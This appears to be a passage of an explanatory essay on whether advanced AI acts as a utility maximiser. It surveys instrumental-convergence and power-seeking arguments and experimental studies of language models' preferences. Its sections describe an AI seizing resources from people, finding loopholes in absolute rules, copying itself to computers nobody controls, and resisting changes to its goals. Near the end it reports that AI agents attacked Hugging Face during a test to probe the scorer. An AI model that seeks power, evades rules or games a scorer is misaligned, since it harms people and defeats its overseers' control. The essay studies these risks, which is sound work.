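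Bales would use expected utility theory alongside game theory, predictive models like this one and looser ideas about goals, rather than look for a single correct model of advanced AI. Game theory would suit a negotiation between two AI systems, while a predictive model might better describe one exploring an unfamiliar place. Bales calls such models "small islands of evidence in a vast sea of uncertainty". He also suspects that knowing what an AI wants may matter more than knowing whether it satisfies the axioms. Someone who knows that a program is trying to win at chess can predict a good deal about its play, and learning that its preferences are complete and transitive would add very little.

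## Would an AI with several goals still seek power and resources?

An AI with several goals would probably still want resources and power, because they help with most things it might care about. It is harder to predict whether it would take them from people. That depends on how much the AI cares about people, how quickly its other goals stop mattering as it achieves them, and whether it refuses to use certain means.

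### Useful for almost anything

Omohundro predicted in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would share certain "drives". Whether a system wants to win at chess or cure a disease, it will get further if it keeps running, keeps its present goals, improves its abilities and acquires more resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental goals would help agents with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom also held that an agent of any intelligence could want almost anything. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of a superintelligence that wants only to dance the Macarena. If both claims are true, we can guess some of an AI's instrumental goals even though we can't guess its final goals.

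Economists had already reasoned like this about wealth. Mill could predict that a merchant would want more money without asking whether he meant to spend it on horses or hospitals. A merchant who wants both has two uses for the money, so adding another final goal needn't weaken the prediction and may strengthen it. The same is true of an AI that wants computing power for several projects.

But Mill had watched people pursue wealth, and he recognised two motives that hold them back, the dislike of work and the taste for present luxuries. Nobody knows what would similarly restrain an advanced AI, which may never get tired. Mill also confined his theory mostly to business, where people usually get wealth by trading, and a trade normally benefits both sides. Gaining power more often comes at someone else's expense, though Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*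 that this isn't always so. If some friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever the others suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it.

Those who fear that AI will take control from humanity also have to show how far it would go in seeking power. Mill thought economists were usually entitled to predict only a tendency, such as that a higher wage will draw more weavers to a town. An AI that wanted slightly more computing power than its developers had given it would fit a similar prediction that AI tends to seek power, and it might be no danger to anyone.

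### What can we predict without knowing the goals?

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. It proves that, in a certain class of models, keeping options open is the best policy for most of the goals an agent could have. In a much simplified version, an AI can shut itself down or settle in any one of nine other states, and each of the ten is equally likely to be its favourite. There is then a 90% chance that it will avoid shutting down. This also covers an AI with several goals, because its ranking of the ten states can reflect all of them.

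Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this danger would be suspiciously easy to remove. We could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", an inescapable set of many harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. With 91 of these states and the original nine alternatives, the same reasoning gives a 91% chance that the AI will choose Dreamland. If a clever AI would notice that all the ways of counting sheep are much like being shut down, and so avoid them, then the number of states was never a good guide to its choice.

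Thorstad also argues that we can infer little about an agent's goals from the goals it could have had. A passer-by has more ways to harm an old lady, such as robbing, blackmailing or murdering her, than to help her across the street. That doesn't make him likely to harm her, because his upbringing didn't pick his values at random. Training doesn't pick an AI's goals at random either. This seems to me the more serious objection, since it applies to any argument that starts from ignorance of an AI's goals and ends with a prediction about a real system.

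Tarsney defends a more limited claim. He says an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money, energy or computing power might, practically any agent that cares what happens will choose it.

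But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the AI can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a 1/3 chance. In the other position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with a 1/6 chance. The table shows the AI's chance of getting an outcome it likes.

| | AI that dislikes only one outcome | AI that likes only one outcome |
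|---|---|---|
| Can rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Can make one outcome more likely | 5/6 | 1/2 |

An AI that is easy to please prefers the first position and one that is hard to please prefers the second, so we can't say which position an AI will seek without knowing which kind it is. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts most about AIs with a good chance of nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. It predicts much less about AIs in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and lose a great deal in pursuing their ambitions.

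Gallow also assumes that an AI's desires are random, and finds that it would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to favour survival or acquiring resources. Part of his disagreement with Tarsney is about whether surviving could leave an AI worse off. Tarsney supposes that a surviving AI could do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. Gallow allows for an AI that wants to be destroyed, and doing nothing wouldn't satisfy that desire.

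### From wanting power to taking it

Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he probably won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk. So even agents with a single goal don't pursue everything that would be useful to have.

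Thorstad separates three easily confused claims: that power may be useful to many agents, that many agents may pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. He uses himself as an example. He finds money useful and hopes to be paid each month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals can have reason to want money for all of them, while one of those goals rules out the quickest way to get it.

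Svarc makes a similar argument in *Defending Alignment*. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but he can have enough that more power would not be better for him. The instrumental convergence thesis doesn't specify how strongly an agent wants power or what it would give up to get it. Svarc was responding to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories*, which sets out the ways humanity might survive extremely powerful AI.

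In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that AIs might want power too weakly to seek human extinction. They say they never claimed to prove that AI would destroy humanity, and argued only that instrumental convergence makes a good outcome somewhat less likely. An AI that people constantly replaced, exploited and frustrated would have stronger reasons to seek power than one they treated well. Countries often hold back because their rivals could harm them, but people might have no way to deter an AI far more powerful than they are.

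This last point weakens the comparison with fathers and bank customers. Thorstad thinks most people find world domination unappealing, and he is probably right. But hardly anyone has had a realistic chance of it, so we can't easily tell how much of people's restraint comes from their other values and how much from their lack of power.

### Dividing 100 units

A small calculation shows how much another goal can change. Suppose an AI controls 100 units of some resource, such as energy, and divides them between its own project, which gets *x*, and people, who get *y*. Let *w* be the weight it gives to people, between 0 and 1. One such AI maximises:

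(1 − *w*) × *x* + *w* × ln(1 + *y*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly. Each extra unit for people matters less to the AI than the one before, while each extra unit for the project matters just as much as the last. The AI gives people another unit only while this does more good, by its own standards, than spending the unit on the project. It stops when *w* / (1 + *y*) equals 1 − *w*, so:

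*y* = *w* / (1 − *w*) − 1

If this is negative, people get nothing. With *w* at 0.5, they get 1 − 1 = 0 units. With *w* at 0.9, they get 9 − 1 = 8.

A second AI gets less and less out of extra units for its project, too. It maximises:

(1 − *w*) × ln *x* + *w* × ln *y*

This AI gives people 100 × *w* units, so they get 10 even when *w* is only 0.1. We can also give either AI a rule that people must have at least 40 units, however much this sets back the project.

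| Units people get | *w* = 0.1 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Second AI | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| First AI with the rule | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Second AI with the rule | 40 | 50 | 90 |

So we learn very little from knowing only that an AI gives people's welfare a weight of 0.9. We also need to know how each goal's value grows as the AI puts more into it.

The shape matters even more when the AI has more to divide. With a million units, the first AI still gives people only 8 when *w* is 0.9, while the second gives them 100,000 even when *w* is 0.1. The first AI is a simple case of what Thorstad calls "rapid swamping", a form of severe misalignment in which an AI could achieve so much of some other goal that this outweighs the harm of disempowering people. With only ten units, the first AI would also give people 8 and might look fairly considerate.

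Both AIs would like more than 100 units, but they would accept different risks to get them. Suppose each could try to seize more, ending up with 10,000 units if it succeeded and 1 if it failed. With *w* at 0.5, the first AI values resources in proportion to their amount, so it would try if its chance of success were above about 1%. The second would try only if its chance were above 50%, because success multiplies its resources by 100 and failure divides them by 100. The second AI's caution offers some protection while people can still make failure likely, but both AIs would try if success were almost certain.

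The second AI's 10 units for people may not be generous either. If people already held 60 of the 100, the AI would take 50 from them. Both formulas count only how much each side ends up with, whereas Thorstad's objection to robbing banks is partly to the robbery itself. Tarsney accepts that an AI might dislike seeking power in itself, but adds that if we know nothing about its goals, it might just as easily enjoy it.

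### Many strange goals

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training would leave a superintelligent AI with many strange goals, and that almost none of them would be best served by a world with people in it. Yudkowsky has said elsewhere that an AI that wants a hundred things is no safer than one that wants only paperclips.

The division example partly supports them. Suppose the AI has a hundred equally important projects, each with the second AI's kind of diminishing value, but doesn't care about people. It spends one unit on each project and people get nothing. Diminishing value makes an AI spread its resources over the goals it has, so having more goals doesn't help people if none of those goals is about them.

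But if one of the hundred goals is for people to do well, people get one unit out of 100, or 10,000 out of a million. So even a little concern for people could leave them with a great deal in a very rich world. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether training is likely to produce such a goal, and in the right form.

Thorstad is fairly optimistic about this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave everyone tumours so that it could test treatments on them. Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected it because the aim was to save lives and prevent suffering. The answer shows that a model trained on human writing can recognise what is wrong with the plan, but it is weaker evidence about what a much more capable system would do. Still, such training makes concern for people more likely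 than a random choice of goals would. It could also produce a slightly wrong version of that concern. For instance, an AI that valued messages of thanks might find something that could write them using fewer resources than people do.

### Rules that nothing outweighs

The rule that people must have 40 units was effective at every weight in the table. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes the related safeguard of training AI systems never to perform certain acts, however much good those acts might do. Barrington argues that if an AI concluded that it ought to kill millions of people, it would be far more likely that its goals had gone wrong than that we would want it to go ahead.

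If an absolute rule made an AI refuse every risk of killing someone, the AI could do almost nothing, because nearly every action carries some tiny risk of this kind. Barrington's solution is to add rounding to a version of the lexicographic ranking that the waterworks manager used. The AI calculates how badly each act would be expected to violate its duties, rounds the result, and compares the acts' other benefits only if the rounded figures are equal.

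Suppose killing one person counts as −1 and the AI rounds to the nearest 0.1. A 1% risk of killing one person counts as −0.01, which rounds to zero, so the AI may take that risk if it has a good enough reason. A 1% risk of killing 1,000 people counts as −10, so the rule still applies. The AI could get round the rule by taking a hundred separate 1% risks, which together would kill one person on average. Barrington therefore suggests making the rounding finer as the AI takes more risks.

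An AI like this wouldn't maximise expected utility. Barrington imagines a man aiming a revolver at a woman. It has 100 chambers, one of them loaded. He has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. If the first chamber is loaded, firing will kill her, but many other people will die if he doesn't fire. If another chamber is loaded, firing will only frighten her, and not firing will do no harm. If he knew which chamber was loaded, he would refuse to fire in either case. Since he doesn't know, he fires, because he treats a 1% risk of killing her as zero and he might save many people. This violates a principle closely related to independence.

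Barrington doesn't think competition or training would push such an AI to give up its rules. Developers could punish it for taking a forbidden risk even when the risk turned out well, so it would have nothing to gain from breaking the rules. They could also train one part of the system to propose plans and another to veto them.

That is a reasonable answer to the argument from exploitation, but loopholes are a bigger worry. An AI that still wanted something the rule blocked would have a reason to look for them. Barrington's example is an AI that mustn't kill people and instead makes them so miserable that they kill themselves. A rule against taking too much power would be even harder to write, because an AI can gain power through individually harmless acts, such as buying computers or becoming indispensable to a government.

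### Goals that change with the situation

All these calculations assume that the AI has fixed goals. Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power theorems, later helped develop "shard theory", which holds that people's values are made up of many learned influences that different situations activate. Some writers extend this to AI. A system might care about accuracy when it is writing a report and about winning when it is playing a game, without any aim that lasts from one task to the next. Power often takes a long time to acquire, so an AI like this might never want it for long enough to get it.

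One argument for this view is that there are far more ways for goals to vary than to stay fixed. If an AI could have any of ten goals in each of five situations, there are 100,000 (10⁵) possible combinations, and only ten of them have the same goal throughout. The argument has the same weakness as counting the ways an AI could avoid shutdown, since training doesn't produce these combinations at random. Developers who want AI systems to run long projects have a reason to train them to keep the same goal in many situations.

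An economist could still describe the AI with a single utility function by counting the situation as part of each outcome, as with the guest and the last apple. But that wouldn't let us predict that the AI would seek power, because the function might assign no value to resources once the task changed.

An AI that noticed its goals shifting might try to stop them, since its present goals will probably be served less well if it later stops pursuing them. Gallow's result about preserving desires supports this. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Even if they are right, an AI might still preserve them. It might also do something irreversible, such as copying itself to computers that nobody else controls, before the situation changed and it no longer wanted to.

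## Do today's AI systems behave like utility maximisers?

Today's AI systems behave only partly like utility maximisers. When researchers ask a language model, a program trained to produce text, to choose between pairs of outcomes, its choices are usually consistent enough that a utility function fitted to some of them can predict others. But irrelevant details can change its choices, and a model may seem generous in a questionnaire but selfish in a game. A recent test also found no sign that models do better work when it would bring about outcomes they rank highly.

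### What would count as evidence?

Any record of behaviour fits some utility function if researchers can redescribe the outcomes afterwards, so a useful test must fix the descriptions in advance. Researchers can check whether a model makes the same choice when they reword the question or swap the order of the options. They can also fit a utility function to some of its choices and see whether it predicts the rest, or compare the model's actions with its answers. For example, a model that ranks clean rivers above cheap packaging should sometimes pay more for less polluting packaging when it buys supplies for a company.

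A model could pass the first two tests and fail the third. An art dealer could rank 500 paintings by how much a client would like them without wanting any of them herself. Similarly, a language model learns from human writing, so it could rank outcomes consistently just by reproducing what people generally think of them.

Even if a model's answers to one set of questions fit a utility function, its answers to another set may not. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a single utility function, measured in dollars, could reproduce the figures a model gives when it converts someone's description of their tastes into numbers. The paper points out that even passing this test would show consistency only for the items and prompts tested.

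### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made an influential case that language models have utility functions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed two events at a time to 23 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and asked which the model would prefer. The model had to answer A or B. Because answers vary, they usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options. The 500 events form 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked only about those likely to be most informative.

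They assumed that a model's utility for an outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average, *μ*, with variance *σ*². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then:

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability, using the bell-shaped normal curve. Suppose three outcomes have averages of 1.5, 0.5 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, so that the denominator is 1. The model should choose the first over the second 84% of the time, the second over the third 69% of the time, and the first over the third 93% of the time. A researcher who knew the variances could predict the third figure from the first two, but the prediction would be wrong if the model's preferences were circular.

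The predictions were better for more capable models, as measured by a general-knowledge exam. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with a quarter if choices were random. The value larger models put on a gamble was also closer to the average value they put on its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities predict more than forced choices, but the models only had to state a choice, not act on it.

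Some of the preferences were disturbing. Curves fitted to GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference when asked directly.

Mazeika and colleagues rated each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, to test whether models prefer outcomes that give AIs more power. Models at all levels of capability moderately favoured non-coercive power, while the more capable ones tended to disfavour coercive power. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues accept that this doesn't show the models resisting attempts to change them.

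### Order, wording and a third option

When forced to choose between two outcomes labelled A and B, some models answer A whichever outcome it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a way of expressing indifference. They average the answers over both orders, so a model that always answers A is recorded as choosing each outcome 50% of the time. Utility functions fitted to these averages predicted new choices better. This is a sensible way to measure a preference, but an office assistant with the same habit would favour whichever of two similar suppliers was listed first.

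The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors to them or surrounded them with computer code. However, two sets of utilities can be closely correlated even if they rank many nearly equal options differently.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments. Each investment had an expected return, *μ*, and a standard deviation, *σ*, which measures how widely the return might vary. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. For the seven models with publicly available weights, Buchanan and Foster could see how strong each preference was from the scores the model gave the letters before answering.

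Every model avoided investments that were plainly worse. Circular preferences were rare, too. On an index where 1 means none at all, eleven models scored above 0.95 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. Buchanan and Foster then fitted a simple utility function:

utility = *μ* − *β* × (*σ*² + *μ*²)

The number *β* measures dislike of risk, and the estimates ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one investment has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 8% and 25%. With *β* at 0.003, their utilities are 4.6 and 5.9, so the model picks the riskier one. With *β* at 0.011, the utilities are 3.6 and 0.4, so it picks the safer one. Two companies could therefore give the same vague instruction to different models and end up with quite different portfolios.

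The models did much worse when Buchanan and Foster added a third, clearly inferior investment. This shouldn't change the odds that an agent with fixed utilities picks one of the original two over the other, but it did for every model. On an index where 1 means no effect, scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for the smaller version of Llama 3.1. For both Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, the larger model did worse than the smaller one. Two pairs are weak evidence, but they don't fit the idea that larger models are always more consistent.

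This is a fairly mild form of menu dependence. The extra investment usually changed how strongly a model preferred one of the other two, but not which one it preferred, so it would change the choice only when the two were close. Buchanan and Foster also trained a model towards a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched that target. At least for choices this simple, a developer can train a model to follow a chosen utility function.

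Wording that suggests a purpose has a larger effect. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version of a product when the wording suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. An economist could reasonably count a treat and an ordinary purchase as different goods. But models also chose the premium version 36% more often when the buyer paid with a gift card rather than from a bank account. That is harder to explain in the same way, although people do something similar.

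### Budgets

The consistency test that Andreoni and Miller gave their students is easy to adapt for a language model, since the researcher only has to describe the prices and ask the model to divide a budget. In 2023, Yiting Chen and colleagues found that ChatGPT made more consistent budget decisions than people did, as *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) recounts. The following year, Narun Raman and colleagues published STEER, a set of tests that scored models on many separate elements of economic rationality. Both studies tested models that developers have long since replaced.

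*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such results as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices. The theory also assumes a single agent facing a series of budgets, and a model answering in separate conversations may not be a single agent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests keeping the model in one role and testing its consistency only within that role. This seems fair, because an actor isn't irrational for choosing differently as Hamlet and as Falstaff. But passing the test in one role tells us little about what the model will choose in another.

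Researchers usually turn the measure of inconsistency that Andreoni and Miller used into a score, on which a perfectly consistent shopper gets 1. The shopper with the tea and coffee, who spent £9 when the other bundle cost £6, gets 6/9, or 0.67.

### Sharing money

Researchers have also had language models play the games in which people act less selfishly than economic man. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies found that models reject low offers in the ultimatum game, much as people do, unless the prompt tells them to act as pure maximisers.

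These refusals are hard to interpret. A person who rejects £2 gives up £2, but nobody pays the model. Its training data also probably included descriptions of the game, so it may be reproducing what people usually do. Small changes to the prompt can affect its choices too, so *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) gave models many neutral variations of the instructions from human dictator games.

Ultimatum game offers are no easier to interpret. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a model's average offer to estimate its aversion to receiving more than the other player. But a selfish proposer may also offer a third of the money because he expects responders to reject smaller offers.

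In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), pairs of agents playing repeatedly cooperated while they valued the prize similarly, but switched suddenly to selfish play when one valued it much more than the other. Agents also played erratically when they knew only the total of everyone's moves, although the total was enough to work out their own payoffs. This would be odd if they cared only about those payoffs, but a player who wants to reward or punish the others needs to know what each of them did.

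### Generous answers and selfish moves

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of evidence in three recent models, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. Each model took fifteen tests of its preferences, ten of them established and five designed for the study, which included dividing money and paying to protect the environment. It also played three games in which its own interests could conflict with its partner's. The partner was a simple program whose rule the model knew. For each setting, Abels and colleagues estimated how much weight the model gave to each player's money, to inequality and to the environment. Leaving out the last two, its utility is:

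(1 − *a*) × own money + *a* × partner's money

Without instructions about what to value, all three models had an *a* of about 0.5 in the tests, which means their choices gave the partner's interests as much weight as their own. In the games, *a* was close to zero.

The difference can reverse a prediction. Suppose each token a player contributes to a common project returns 0.4 tokens to him and 0.9 to his partner, so he loses 0.6 and his partner gains 0.9. If *a* is 0.5, contributing a token is worth 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.9 = +0.15 to him, so he gives everything. If *a* is zero, it is worth −0.6, so he gives nothing. In a game like this, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 kept far more for themselves than their test answers predicted, and Gemma 4 kept somewhat more. Poor planning doesn't explain the gap, because Abels and colleagues compared only last rounds, when a model had no future rounds to plan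 for.

None of the models gave inequality much weight in either setting. Fehr and Schmidt's formula would therefore be a poor model of these systems.

What Abels and colleagues learned about a model from one game helped predict its moves in the others, so the models weren't behaving randomly. The predictions improved when the researchers allowed for mistakes and short-sightedness instead of assuming perfect maximisation. One possible explanation for the gap is that models treat games as contests to win and questions about sharing as occasions to be kind. That would fit the idea that a system's goals depend on its situation, though the experiment doesn't establish it.

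Instructions changed the models' preferences a great deal. The average *a* in the games was 0.05 when prompts told the models to value only their own money, and 0.93 when prompts told them to value only their partner's. But when they were told to care only about the environment, their environmental weight was 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. Economists usually take a person's preferences as given, but a user can replace many of a model's preferences with a sentence or two. A utility function fitted to a model's choices therefore describes the model together with its prompt.

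### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

If a model's preferences matter, they should affect more than its answers to questions about them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the held-out choices. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese.

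Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version the model had ranked the outcome high, and in the other it had ranked it low. A panel of other language models then compared the two pieces of work without knowing which version each came from. Zhou and Ackerman ran similar comparisons for other changes to the prompt.

| First version | Second version | How often judges preferred the first |
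|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong encouragement to do well | No encouragement | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure comes from 8,400 pairs of prompts and is no different from chance. Encouragement had a large effect, so the judges could evidently detect better work.

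This result alone doesn't refute the claim that models maximise utility. Most of the outcomes were lives saved in different countries, religions or species. A doctor who could save only one of two patients might have a definite preference, yet treat both with equal care if she could save both. A maximiser whose utility didn't fall with effort would also do its best each time, since either outcome is better than nothing.

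But the models weren't doing their best. In the comparison about encouragement, success would fund care at a children's hospital in both versions, yet the models did better when someone urged them to. An agent trying to bring about the best outcome wouldn't have needed urging, unless it doubted that the sponsor would fund the care. The models did worse when success would lead to harm, so consequences can affect what a model does. However, developers train models to avoid harm, so this could be a learned reaction to harmful requests.

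AI models' preferences may show more clearly in their advice than in their effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had little or no consistent effect on how well they did a task. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models' stated values often differed from their choices in realistic situations.

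### Consistent errors or a hot mess?

An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether AI systems do this by splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a system's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose a parcel will take 10 days to arrive and three programs each estimate the wait repeatedly.

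| Estimates in days | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 10 or 16, equally often | 9 | 9 | 18 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. They measured it on science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, adapting the formula to each task. Their main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, and they usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

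The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This could be because harder questions take longer, but long attempts were still more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, even though they were about as accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes incoherence, because a model may go on for longer when its reasoning is already confused.

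Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning the models learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. But they had learned by copying single steps, so they had no practice at recovering from their own mistakes. Training by trial and error might have given them that practice.

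Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a bad goal consistently. This goes further than their measurements support. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 9 to 3, the share rises from 50% to 75%, although total error falls from 18 to 4.

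Most of the tasks also had a right answer that training had encouraged the model to find. A model that always gives the same wrong answer about chemistry has a false belief rather than a bad goal. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that training didn't aim at the wrong thing in these tasks. When training does aim at the wrong thing, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as the other errors shrink. Their results are therefore less informative about a capable system that has reliably learned the wrong goal, the case that worries people most.

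They also argue from theory that almost none of the ways a complicated system could behave amount to pursuing a fixed goal, so we shouldn't expect AI systems to do so without considerable effort. This argument has the same weakness as counting the ways an AI could avoid shutdown, because training doesn't pick behaviour at random. Developers also have a commercial reason to make that effort, since customers want systems that work every time. One way to make a system more reliable is to average several attempts at a question. In their tests, averaging four attempts cut the variance to about a quarter, but this method can't be used for actions that can't be undone.

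### Inferring motives from behaviour

During a test, AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that their main motive seemed to be to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers.

Such a judgement can help predict what similar agents would do. An agent that wants the answers should stop once it has them, while one that wants to understand the scorer should keep investigating. But a single episode is consistent with many utility functions. An agent might investigate a scorer to get a higher score, or because its training rewarded doing so, without any aim that lasts beyond the task. As with the robot at the cupboard, the agent's beliefs matter as well as its goals. An agent that thinks the rules allow something differs from one that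 knows they don't, even if both do the same thing.

Investigators can often read what an AI agent wrote while it was working, which economists can't do with merchants. This written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may leave out what caused the action, as people's explanations of their own behaviour often do.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced an agent's misbehaviour, and whether the agent would have done worse in other circumstances. Experiments can help answer the second question. Researchers could, for example, give similar agents a full explanation of how a test is scored and see whether they still break the rules. If they do so just as often, a wish to understand the scorer probably wasn't the main reason.
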